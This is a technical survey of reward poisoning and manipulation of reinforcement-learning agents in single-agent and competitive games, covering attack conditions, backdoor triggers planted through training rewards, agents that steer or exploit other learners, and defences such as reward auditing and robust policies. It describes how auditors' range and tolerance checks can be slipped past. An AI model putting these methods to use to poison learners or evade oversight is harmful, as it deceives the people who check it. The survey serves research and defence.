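3. The weights stay within a fixed limit on their overall size.

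Let ε* be the largest margin that meets all three requirements. By the paper's theorem, the problem is attackable if ε* is above zero. An attacker can then make any no-regret learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If ε* is zero or less, the paper calls the problem "intrinsically robust", though its argument for exactly zero covers only fixed reward changes. For negative values, the proof shows that at least one standard no-regret learner resists every attack whose total reward change grows that slowly. Other learners may be easier to attack, and an attacker who makes larger total changes may still succeed.

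Finding ε* requires solving a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can do efficiently if the numbers of situations and actions are finite. The attacker also needs to know the features, the rewards and how actions lead from one situation to another. The paper proposes a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know these. During roughly the first √T of T episodes, the attacker steers the agent towards the target and collects data. After that, the attacker applies a fixed penalty to other actions and makes small corrections to the rewards for following the target. Under several assumptions about the data and the learner, the total cost grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. If the method finds no workable penalty, the problem may still be vulnerable to another attack.

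### Tests on three control tasks

The paper's main experiments use three standard control tasks, each with a single agent. In MountainCar, a car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the attacker wants it to climb the opposite hill. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forwards as fast as possible, and the attacker wants it to run backwards. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, and the attacker wants the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees to the right.

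None of these tasks is naturally linear, so the researchers trained a system to find features that make them approximately linear. The training is partly random and produces different features each time, so the same task could be classified as vulnerable in one run and robust in another by the sign of ε*. For each task, the researchers collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

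The experiments used two measures of success. The first was whether the attack changed rewards less as time went on, judged by fitting a straight line to the early growth of the total reward change and checking whether later totals fell below it. The second was the agent's behaviour, for example whether the robot's average speed was negative. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the prediction.

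| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MountainCar** | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| **HalfCheetah** | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| **Pendulum** | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The attack almost always succeeded where the condition predicted it would. But in 7 to 12 per cent of the versions rated robust, the agent still showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out success with small changes to the rewards. The behaviour tests are also fairly lenient. In MountainCar, the car counts as following the target if its average position is to the left of its starting point, even if it never climbs the left-hand hill.

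Another experiment, on randomly generated linear problems, measured how errors in the attacker's model affect the rating. Problems with ε* above 0.1 or below −0.1 kept the same rating at least 98 per cent of the time, even with the most noise added to the reward weights. For problems between those values, the share that kept their rating fell from 98 to 60 per cent as the noise increased. Noise in the features had a larger effect, and even small amounts often changed the rating. This matters for the control tasks because their features are learned approximations.

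The ratings therefore describe particular sets of learned features, and the paper gives no guarantee for the original tasks. The results don't show that HalfCheetah, for example, is safe or unsafe, because the same task produced 100 safe versions and 100 unsafe ones.

Applying the condition to a competitive game would be even harder, because it assumes that the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each situation follow fixed rules. The condition may still apply if the opponent never changes its policy, since the agent can then treat the opponent as part of the environment. But if the opponent is also learning, the agent's problem changes as they play, and a rating calculated at the start may soon be out of date.

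### Neural networks that compete

Other researchers have attacked the rewards of single neural-network agents. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the Policy Contrast Attack, which changes recorded rewards and doesn't require access to the learner's inner workings. Other attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent meets a particular signal. In a 2020 attack, the attacker added a coloured block to what the agent saw and changed the agent's rewards during training to favour a chosen action whenever the block appeared.

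Adding a fixed bonus or penalty is not always enough to plant a backdoor. *SleeperNets* (2024) proves this with an example in which the target action earns a bonus and the wrong action an equal penalty. An agent that takes the wrong action at the start receives the penalty once, but then reaches a situation where it can earn the bonus repeatedly. If it gives later rewards enough weight, it will choose the wrong action. The two-step game has the same difficulty, but here the attacker's own bonuses make the wrong action attractive.

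There is much less work on reward changes in competitive settings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), an agent learns to defend a computer network, and an attacker can reverse the sign of some of the agent's rewards, for example in 5 per cent of its experiences. The attacker tries to maximise the agent's training error rather than teach it a chosen way to play.

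*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to steering a neural-network agent in a competitive game. The attacker is an opponent that the victim's developer has downloaded to train against. It can't see the victim's policy or edit the victim's rewards, and it makes only legal moves. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a short sequence of moves as a trigger. If the victim responds with the sequence the attacker wants, the attacker starts losing on purpose. This raises the victim's reward, so the victim learns to respond to the trigger that way. Once the attacker has given up a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing to win.

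After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it to make the victim play badly. Liu and colleagues report that, with triggers in 3 per cent of the training data, the victim responded as intended more than 90 per cent of the time at best, and its average total reward fell by about 80 per cent. An attacker can therefore use rewards to train a chosen response into a neural network that is competing with another agent. But these rewards were genuine, and the opponent had to lose to provide them, so the experiment doesn't show how well false rewards would work or how much an attacker would have to change the real ones.

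Nobody appears to have published an experiment that edits one player's rewards in a competitive game between neural-network agents and measures the change in that player's win rate. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which studies attacks on training from human preferences, names only two papers on corrupted rewards or actions in multi-agent learning, Liu and Lai's on live attacks and Wu and colleagues' on recorded data. Both study games small enough to represent in tables. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* lists Go, chess, robot soccer and automated trading among the systems that could be at risk because they can learn from past data, but notes that nobody had investigated the threat in any of them.

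The step from small tables to large competitive systems is therefore untested. The theorems assume learners that either have a known limit on their regret or can solve the game they infer from a record. A large neural network trained against changing opponents usually has neither guarantee. It might miss a small advantage that a no-regret learner would eventually find, or apply a false lesson in situations where the attacker never changed anything.

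## What can a competitor do from inside the game?

In most of this research, the tamperer can edit a reward table, a reward signal or a record of past play. A rival player usually can't, but it may be able to send the other agent extra rewards if the game has a channel for them. It can also give its own agent a different objective, or choose its moves with the other agent's learning in mind.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a competitor that can't change a no-regret learner's rewards has very little to gain. If v is the highest average reward the learner can guarantee itself, then whatever the competitor does, some single action would have earned the learner at least v per round. A no-regret learner does about as well as that action in the long run, so the competitor's long-run average can't exceed −v. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and no pattern of throws can win more than a vanishing amount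 per round against such a learner. To gain more, a competitor needs a way to change the learner's rewards, a game in which the players' interests partly coincide, or a learner without the no-regret guarantee.

### Learning what reward to send

Some researchers let agents reward each other, hoping this will help them cooperate. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built an agent called LIO that learns which rewards to send. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy for its own moves and a separate neural network, the incentive function, which uses the other agents' actions to set a reward for each of them. A recipient adds these rewards to its reward from the game and learns from the total.

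An ordinary learner finds it hard to discover what a gift is good for. It learns from the rewards it collects within one episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it. LIO therefore includes the recipient's learning in its own calculation:

1. The agents play an episode, and the sender hands out gifts.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its total reward.
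3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. The sender adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the game in the second episode, minus a charge for the gifts it gave in the first.

For the fourth step, the sender differentiates through the recipient's update. By the chain rule, the effect of a slightly larger gift on the sender's reward is

(change in the recipient's policy per unit of gift) × (change in the sender's reward per unit of change in that policy).

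In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators lose 1 each and two defectors lose 2 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1, whatever the other does. Let g_C be the gift for cooperating, g_D the gift for defecting and k the size of the recipient's learning step. One update changes the recipient's probability of cooperating by

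k · (g_C − g_D − 1).

The sender gains 2 whenever the recipient cooperates instead of defecting. Raising g_C by one unit increases the sender's expected reward after the next update by 2k, and raising g_D by one unit lowers it by 2k. The sender therefore keeps raising g_C and lowering g_D, and once g_C exceeds g_D by more than 1, the recipient starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents using these exact updates converge to mutual cooperation, because each rewards the other for cooperating.

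That proof doesn't subtract gifts from the sender's own reward. If it did, with k at 0.1 and a recipient that cooperates half the time, one more unit of g_C would gain the sender 0.2 after the next update but lose it 0.5 per round. The recipient's cooperation would build up over many updates, but the sender looks only one update ahead, so subtracting the full gift would stop it giving. Yang and colleagues found that subtracting too much drives the gifts to zero before either side has learned what the gifts do. They set the weight on this deduction to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in their largest game. Because the senders in those experiments gave up little or nothing, their gifts were more like edits to the recipient's reward than transfers from the sender.

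### What the senders achieved

Yang and colleagues designed a small game called the Escape Room for these tests. An agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for any other move. With two agents, the best possible total is 9, because one has to lose 1 pulling the lever so that the other can get 10. In 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to 9, and groups of three to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Ordinary learners with an extra "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run.

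LIO also worked in Cleanup, where agents see only images of a map. Apples grow when somebody clears waste from a river, but an agent at the river can't pick them. In five runs with two agents, one learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. An agent can therefore learn to give rewards that direct a neural network in a game far too large for a reward table, although the agents in Cleanup have a common interest that pure competitors lack.

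The sender in Cleanup did not always reward the right behavior. At regular points in training, the researchers paired it with scripted agents. For most of the first 35,000 episodes, it gave them much more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent it trained with had stopped missing by then, so the sender may have lost the ability to distinguish misses from successful cleaning.

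The outcome is less cooperative when only one agent can send rewards. Paired with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, LIO defected and rewarded the other agent for cooperating. Their combined reward from the game was about −3, with 0 for the sender and −3 for the recipient. Mutual defection would have given them −2 each. If a gift of slightly more than 1 has real value for the recipient's owner, the owner does slightly better than under mutual defection. If the gift is only a number in the learning process, the owner loses 3 instead of 2, and the sender does better by 2 than under mutual defection without giving up anything of value.

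In a one-sided Escape Room, only the sender could use the door and only the recipient could pull the lever. The recipient's average reward ended up below 0 even with the gifts included, though it would have got 0 by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that early gifts made it favour the lever, and that it explored less as training went on. It kept pulling even when the gifts no longer offset the penalty for moving. A no-regret learner would eventually have stopped, since staying put was better.

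Yang and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. They propose connecting their work to research on reward tampering, citing Everitt and Hutter. They also note that agents in their system can't refuse the rewards other agents give them.

### Abusing the channel

*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of misuse with LIO agents controlling simulated robots. In one attack, the adversary gives every other robot a constant reward of 50, more than any other reward available in the Escape Room. The robots sometimes completed the task during the first 1,800 or so episodes, while they were still exploring, but their success rate then collapsed.

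Nikkhoo and colleagues argue that the constant swamps every other reward, so the robots have nothing left to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same number to every entry of a one-stage reward table leaves all comparisons between actions unchanged, and a no-regret learner would behave as before. Some learning algorithms would find the small differences harder to detect next to such a large number. But the constant may also change which behaviour is best. An Escape Room episode ends when somebody leaves, and otherwise after five steps. If the adversary sends 50 at every step, as the formula for the attack suggests, a robot collects 60 by leaving at the first step and 250 by staying for all five, so the constant rewards it for not finishing the task.

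In the second attack, which doesn't require false rewards, the adversary ignores the rewards other agents send it but keeps sending its own, chosen by the usual LIO method. It can then reward the others for doing the unpleasant work without being induced to do that work itself. In the Escape Room and the prisoner's dilemma, it consistently earned more than the other agents.

In the Escape Room, this also helped the group learn faster. The time to reach the best total fell from 20,000 episodes to 12,500 with two robots, and from 14,000 to 10,500 with four robots, two of them needed at the lever. This is probably because the robots have less to work out about who does what when gifts can't persuade one of them to pull the lever. An overseer who measured only how quickly the robots completed their task might therefore mistake the attack for an improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, however,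 the best total requires both players to cooperate, and an agent that ignores gifts has no reason to.

Nikkhoo and colleagues compare these attacks with two in which the adversary changes only its own moves, either standing still or trying to minimize its own reward. Both reduced the success rate to zero when the task needed every robot. When the task needed only three of the four robots, the other three completed it without the adversary. Refusing to take part works only if the other robots depend on the adversary, but a false reward can also affect robots that don't.

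*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews earlier work on agents that shape each other's rewards and argues that the safety of this approach is largely unexamined. Most of the studies it reviews used groups of similar agents trained in the same way. An agent that learns from rewards given by other agents relies on their judgement of what it should do, which is risky if one of them is a competitor.

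The review's main example uses Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster where more of them are left. An agent with an unlimited supply of gifts could reward the others for exploring very little. They would learn to leave most of the apples alone, and the giver could pick them. This example is hypothetical, and it assumes that giving doesn't reduce the giver's own reward. Chelărescu reports that in Lupu and Precup's experiments on giving in Harvest, the most successful arrangement deducted each gift from the giver's reward. Under that rule, the agent would have to give up some of the reward it got from the apples.

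### Changing one's own agent's objective

A competitor that cannot change its rival's reward can still change its own agent's reward. Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by handing the negotiation to somebody with different incentives. People may not believe a driver who threatens to sue over a small accident, because a lawsuit would cost more than it was worth. An insurance company that makes the same threat is more convincing because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

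John Vickers applied this idea to competing firms in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Steven Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), worked out which incentives owners would choose for their managers. An owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who is told to care about something else as well.

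Take two firms that each decide how much of the same product to make. The price falls by 1 for every unit sold, and the price at zero output exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1's profit is

(12 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁.

Firm 1 does best by making (12 − q₂)/2 units, and firm 2 by making (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 4. Each then earns 4 per unit, for a profit of 16.

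Now suppose the owner of firm 1 tells its agent to add 3 to its reward for every unit it makes. The agent maximises (15 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁, so it makes (15 − q₂)/2 units. Firm 2 still follows its old rule. Both rules hold when firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. Each unit now earns only 3, but firm 1 sells enough units that its profit rises to 18, while firm 2's drops to 9.

The extra 3 per unit counts toward the agent's reward but not the owner's income. With firm 2 making 3 units, the agent even produces more than is best for the owner. Firm 1 would earn the most, a profit of 20.25, by making 4.5 units. But an agent that pursued profit alone would not have pushed firm 2 down to 3.

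Firm 2's owner can do the same. If both owners choose the bonus that is best for them given the other's choice, each adds 2.4 per unit.

| Agents' objectives | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Earned per unit | Profits of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both maximise profit** | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| **Only firm 1's agent gets a bonus, of 3 per unit** | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| **Both agents get a bonus, of 2.4 per unit** | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

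Both owners now earn less than they did with honest objectives, though their customers get more units at a lower price. The choice of objectives is itself a prisoner's dilemma, and neither owner can earn more by changing its objective alone. An owner who dropped the bonus of 2.4 while the other kept it would earn 10.24 instead of 11.52. If neither used a bonus, either could raise its profit from 16 to 17.92 by adding one of 2.4.

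An owner could produce the same effect by rewarding a manager partly for revenue, as in the models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas. If making a unit costs 6, a manager whose objective is half profit and half revenue treats the cost as 3, which is equivalent to a bonus of 3 per unit.

The direction of the change depends on the kind of competition. When firms selling similar but distinct products compete by setting prices, an owner gains by making its manager less eager to sell. The manager raises prices, the rival raises its own in response, and both firms earn more. So changing one's own agent's reward doesn't always hurt the competitor, and sometimes customers lose by paying higher prices.

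### Does the rival have to see the change?

The usual objection to strategic delegation is that a secret objective can't influence a rival who chooses its move in advance. If firm 2 expects firm 1's agent to maximise profit, it makes 4 units whatever bonus the agent has secretly been given. If the bonus leads the agent to make 6 units, firm 1 earns 12 instead of 16. Announcing the bonus may not help either. If firm 2 believed the announcement and cut its output to 3 units, firm 1's owner would want to cancel the bonus secretly and make 4.5 units. If firm 2 foresees this, it won't believe the announcement.

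Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that a player who moves first can lose the whole advantage of doing so if the other player sees the move even slightly imperfectly. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 will choose the bonus, it will dismiss any sign to the contrary as a mistake and make 3 units anyway. Firm 1 then has no reason to choose the bonus. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that this result covers only equilibria in which players do not randomise. If they can randomise, there is also an equilibrium close to the original one when the observations are nearly accurate.

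A more direct reply is that a learner doesn't have to know why its opponent behaves as it does. Suppose both firms start at 4 units and take turns adjusting to the other's latest output. With the bonus of 3, firm 1's agent moves to 5.5, firm 2 responds with 3.25, firm 1 moves to 5.875 and firm 2 to about 3.06. Their outputs approach 6 and 3, even though firm 2 has seen only quantities. Firm 1's profit falls from 16 to 13.75 after its first move, then rises to about 17.9 when firm 2 responds. The owner who reported a false value in Kolumbus and Nisan's matching pennies game gained in the same way, because the other learner reacted to the agent's play and never saw the report.

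The rival doesn't need to see the changed objective, but firm 1's owner has to keep it in force for longer than the rival takes to respond. If the owner restores the true objective once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1's profit jumps to 20.25 for one round, but firm 2 then starts making more and both firms drift back to 4 units. Firm 1 also gains no lasting advantage if firm 2's owner notices that firm 2's profits are lower and changes its own agent's objective in response.

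### Steering a learner through play

Firm 1 could also have left its agent's reward alone and made 6 units every time. A no-regret rival would learn to make about 3, and firm 1 would get the same 18. Economists use the term Stackelberg value for the best result a player can secure by committing to one action, or one fixed mixture of actions, when the other player chooses its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that a player who knows a no-regret learner's rewards can get arbitrarily close to this value on average, under mild conditions on the game.

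A mixture can be better than a single action. In the following game, the steering player chooses the row and the learner the column, with the steering player's reward first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The steering player gets 1 more from Up than from Down, whichever column the learner picks. But if the steering player always plays Up, the learner chooses Left and both get 1, whereas if it always plays Down, the learner chooses Right and the steering player gets 2. The steering player can raise its average to 2.49 by playing Up in 49 per cent of rounds and Down in the rest. The learner still prefers Right, which gives it 0.51 on average, compared with 0.49 from Left. If Up were played exactly 50 per cent of the time, the learner would have no preference.

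The learner is slow to comply this close to the boundary because Right is better by only 0.02. A learner with a regret of 500 could have chosen Left 25,000 times. If the steering player plays Up only 40 per cent of the time, it averages 2.4 once the learner complies, and the learner can choose Left at most 2,500 times. The best compromise over T rounds loses a total of roughly √(T · regret) compared with the Stackelberg value. For a learner whose regret grows like √T, this loss is T^(3/4), or about 0.03 per round over a million rounds if constants are ignored. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* gives this limit on the loss and a lower bound showing that no method can do much better in general.

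The steering player has to know how often they can play Up before the learner switches to Left. If the learner's reward for Right against Down were 0.9 instead of 1, the learner would switch once the steering player played Up more than about 47 per cent of the time. A steering player who stayed at 49 per cent would then average 0.49 instead of 2.49.

The steering player may be unable to find the boundary by experimenting, because a no-regret learner can use some of its permitted regret to hide its preferences. The earlier impossibility result for unknown rewards holds even when the learner has only two possible reward functions. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's rewards. For every steering method, some no-regret learner keeps the steering player below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The steering player could reach that value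 in either game if it knew which one it was playing.

The steering player can solve the problem if it knows more about the learner's algorithm. Suppose a learner with two actions always shifts its mixture towards whichever action would have been better in the last round. If the steering player plays Up 48 per cent of the time and the learner moves towards Right, the boundary must be above 48 per cent. Each test can halve the remaining range, so ten tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* also covers learners that follow a standard rule called mirror ascent with a known step size. The steering player repeats each of its actions and infers the learner's relative rewards from how the learner adjusts, averaging out any noise. Both methods assume that the players can see each other's exact probabilities, but in most real contests they would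 see only each other's actions.

### Exploiting a known algorithm

A player who knows exactly how its rival learns may be able to predict the rival's next choice. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) study this for Q-learning, a widely used method in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value. After every round, the learners in their experiments update the estimate for the action they just took, moving it 5 per cent of the way towards the reward they received. They nearly always choose the action with the highest estimate.

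The exploiter knows the game, the learning rule and the starting estimates, and sees every action, so it can keep an exact copy of the learner's estimates without access to them. Arslantas and colleagues treat these estimates as a state that the exploiter changes through its own moves. They divide the possible estimates into small intervals and use dynamic programming, a standard method for planning several steps ahead, to find the best move for each combination of intervals.

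A made-up prisoner's dilemma shows how this can benefit the exploiter. Two cooperators get 0.5 each, and two defectors get 0.3 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the learner values cooperation at 0.5 and defection at 0.3. If the exploiter defects once, the learner's estimate for cooperation drops only to 0.475, so it keeps cooperating. The exploiter can then cooperate for a few rounds to raise the estimate again. If it defects in 30 per cent of rounds, the estimate for cooperation stays around 0.35, still above 0.3. The exploiter averages 0.59 and the learner 0.35.

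Always defecting would have earned the learner an average of 0.65 against the same moves. The learner's estimates don't reflect this for a long time, because it updates an action's estimate only when it takes that action, and it rarely defects. Meanwhile, its regret grows by about 0.3 a round, a rate that a no-regret learner couldn't sustain.

In Arslantas and colleagues' simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95 per cent of the time. When an exploiter replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60 per cent, and the exploiter's score rose from 0.104 to 0.205. In a random zero-sum game where each player had four actions, its score rose from 0.447 to 0.534. Each round counts 20 per cent less towards these scores than the one before, so the first ten rounds make up almost nine tenths of the total. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the exploiter does against a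 learner that has just started, and are weak evidence of how long its advantage would last.

The exploiter's knowledge can also benefit the learners. In a three-player game where all players wanted the same thing, replacing one Q-learner with a strategic player raised each player's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. When the strategic player's interests opposed those of the two learners, it reduced its own average loss from 0.147 to 0.081 at their expense. Arslantas and colleagues present these results as a benchmark for what a fully informed opponent could do. An opponent that had to guess the learning rule or its settings would presumably do worse.

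### Teaching a chosen policy by playing alongside

The players discussed so far want a higher reward for themselves. A tamperer may instead want another agent to learn a particular policy, and may control an agent that plays alongside it during training. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) calls the agent in training the victim and the agent the tamperer controls its peer. The tamperer replaces the peer's usual policy with one that makes the target policy the victim's best response. It tries to change the peer's behaviour as little as possible, since a peer that acts strangely is easier to notice.

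The tamperer doesn't need access to the victim's training process. It only has to assume that the victim will learn a nearly optimal response to the peer it plays against. If the victim learns from recorded data, the peer can play the altered policy while somebody records the data. The downloaded opponent in *Fox in the Henhouse*, which lost on purpose to teach a trigger, carries out a similar kind of attack. Other researchers have also trained opponents to defeat agents, but those agents had stopped learning, so their policies didn't change.

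A competitor can't teach some behaviors from inside the game. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, informing is the dominant action, so a tamperer who controls one prisoner but not the rewards can't teach the other prisoner to stay silent.

In longer games, it may be very hard to tell whether a target is within reach. The peer's policy affects both the victim's reward in each situation and how often each situation comes up, so a change that makes the target action better in one situation can make it worse in another. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any suitable peer policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no method can answer the question quickly in every case if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured. By contrast, an attack is always possible for a tamperer who can set the victim's rewards to any value.

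Checking a proposed peer policy is much easier than finding one. If every situation keeps coming up whatever the agents do, the tamperer only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single situation. With ten situations and three actions in each, that takes 20 comparisons instead of one for each of the 59,048 other deterministic policies. Mohammadi and colleagues use this kind of test in a search method for small games and propose a second method for neural networks. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable policy exists.

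Even a policy that the peer can teach may be useless to a competitor. For example, to teach a rival to throw rock, the peer has to lose to rock on average, while a tamperer who edits the rival's rewards can win every round.

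## How can changed rewards be noticed or withstood?

In a game with public rules, an overseer can check every reward by recomputing it from the actions. If the log of a rock-paper-scissors match shows paper against rock and a reward of −1 for the player who threw paper, somebody has changed the reward, since the rules give 1. The check works even though −1 is an ordinary reward in this game, and whether the tamperer edited the reward function, the signal or the stored record.

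To check the rewards, the auditor needs a clean copy of the rules and a log that the tamperer can't edit. In rock-paper-scissors, a tamperer who could edit the log would replace paper with scissors to make a changed reward of −1 look correct. The check also misses action overrides unless the log records both the action the agent chose and the action that took effect. An auditor who finds a changed reward still has to establish whether someone with the right to edit rewards changed it.

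An agent that knows the rules and sees its opponent's actions can do the same calculation and learn from the result, so false rewards don't harm it. The learners in Ma and colleagues' simulations can't do this because they see only their own rewards.

An auditor who doesn't have time to check every round can check a random sample. If a share q of the rounds contains a changed reward, the probability that n checks all miss is (1 − q)^n. In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, each round with changed rewards cost the mafia boss 5, so the share of such rounds can be worked out from the average cost. It was about 14 per cent in the runs of 10,000 rounds, so 20 checks would find one with 95 per cent probability. In the runs of 10 million it was about 0.6 per cent, and the auditor would need about 500 checks for the same probability. Tampering of this kind is easiest to find early, before the learners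 start avoiding the penalties. An auditor who can read the reward function itself can find the two altered cells whether or not anybody plays them.

### When the true reward is uncertain

Some rewards vary at random, and others come from a model trained to imitate human judgements. An auditor can rerun a stored copy of such a model to find later edits, but not false data in its original training. When rewards are random or the training data was false, the auditor has no exact answer to compare with and has to test whether the average reward has moved.

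Suppose a reward has a known true average and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tamperer shifts it by 0.1. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the shift. The standard formula for the number of samples is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 196.

The average of 196 rewards has a standard error of 0.5/√196, or about 0.036. The auditor raises the alarm if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors, about 0.07, from its true value. The shift of 0.1 is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so the auditor detects it 80 per cent of the time.

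Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take 784 samples, four times the original 196. If the auditor has to estimate the true average from an equally large set of clean rewards, the original 196 rises to 392 for each set. The auditor also has to test each combination of actions separately, because a tamperer can raise some rewards and lower others without changing the overall average. With nine combinations, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent raises the requirement from 196 to about 327 samples of each. Collecting that many samples of a combination that comes up in 1 per cent of rounds would take more than 30,000 rounds.

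Small shifts in reward are hard for an auditor to find, but they can't always reverse a learner's preference between two actions. To do that, the tamperer has to shift the comparison by more than the true difference between the actions, so learners are most vulnerable when two actions are nearly tied.

### Range checks and small changes

Checking only that rewards stay within the usual range is much weaker than recomputing them. Han and colleagues point out that strange values are easy to detect after an attack, but values the game already uses can be hard to spot. The tamperer that makes its rival throw rock against paper changes −1 to 1 and 1 to 0, so the altered rewards pass a range check.

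An auditor who compares rewards with the rules but ignores small differences can also miss tampering that changes which choice is better. Suppose the auditor overlooks changes of up to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma. The mafia boss can raise every reward for silence by 0.6 and lower every reward for informing by 0.6. Informing was better by 1, so silence is now better by 0.2, and all the rewards are still between −5 and −1.

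Han and colleagues argue that a defender who diligently catches small changes raises the cost of tampering and may make the attacker give up. For example, making paper against rock the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors has a table cost of 5. If that outcome is worth 8 more to the attacker than the original game, changing the table brings a net gain of 3. If the defender's checks double the cost of each unit of change, the same table costs 10 and the attacker does better by leaving the game alone. Han and colleagues argue from incentives and don't propose a particular test or measure how often a defender would catch a change.

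### Working back to the true rewards

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* showed that some problems have a structure that makes them resistant to small changes to rewards, but an agent usually can't choose its problem. It may be able to limit its losses by reasoning about what an attacker would have done. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who makes a target policy better than all others by a fixed margin while changing the rewards as little as possible. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

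Suppose an agent has three actions, and the attacker wants it to choose A by a margin of 0.1:

| Action | True reward | Reward after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **A (target)** | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 |

The agent sees only the last column, but it knows how this kind of attacker works. A must be the target because it has the highest reward. B is exactly 0.1 behind, as it would be if the attacker had raised A and lowered B just far enough. C is much further behind, so the attacker had no reason to change it. The true rewards must therefore be 0.65 − x for A and 0.55 + x for B, where x is unknown but not negative.

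If the agent chooses A and B equally often, x cancels out and the agent averages 0.6 whatever the true rewards were. No other policy guarantees as much. Choosing A more often could greatly reduce its reward if x is large, and choosing B more often would earn less if x is 0. An agent without this defence would always choose A and earn 0.2, while the best action earns 1. The defence halves the loss from 0.8 to 0.4.

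Banihashem and colleagues extend this to problems with several situations, where the agent can still calculate the defence efficiently. They guarantee that the defended policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the false ones. In some problems, however, the defended agent does worse under certain possible true rewards than an undefended agent that simply follows the attacker's target.

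They also tested the defence in two small navigation tasks. In one, the best policy scored 0.45 and the attacker's target scored −0.26. The defence significantly improved the agent's score in both tasks as long as the agent had not underestimated the attacker's margin. An agent that underestimates the margin finds no suspicious ties and follows the target exactly. An attacker who knows about the defence can exploit this by choosing a larger margin, but that requires bigger changes to the rewards.

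The defence depends on the traces left by one kind of attack on a single agent that learns offline. Han and colleagues' administrator would leave different traces, because it minimises the plain sum of the changes and uses only permitted values. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence by hiding the exact ties. Allowing for approximate ties helps, but it may also cause the agent to treat untouched actions as possibly tampered with.

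### Preparing for the worst allowed attack

An attacker can respond to a defence designed for one attack by switching to another. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for the policy that does best against the worst attack the attacker can make. The defender needs a list of possible manipulations, which can include changes to the situation, the agent's observations, its actions and its rewards. If the list is complete, the agent is guaranteed at least the value calculated for the worst case.

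In one example, an agent has 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid while avoiding lava. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored areas. On its usual route, the agent scores 3 without interference, −100 if the attacker changes what it sees, and −160 if the attacker overrides its actions. The defended agent takes a route between the two areas and still scores 3.

Finding such a policy is NP-hard if the attacker can change what the agent sees. If the attacker can't, and the task has a fixed length and a limited set of possible rewards, finding one takes polynomial time.

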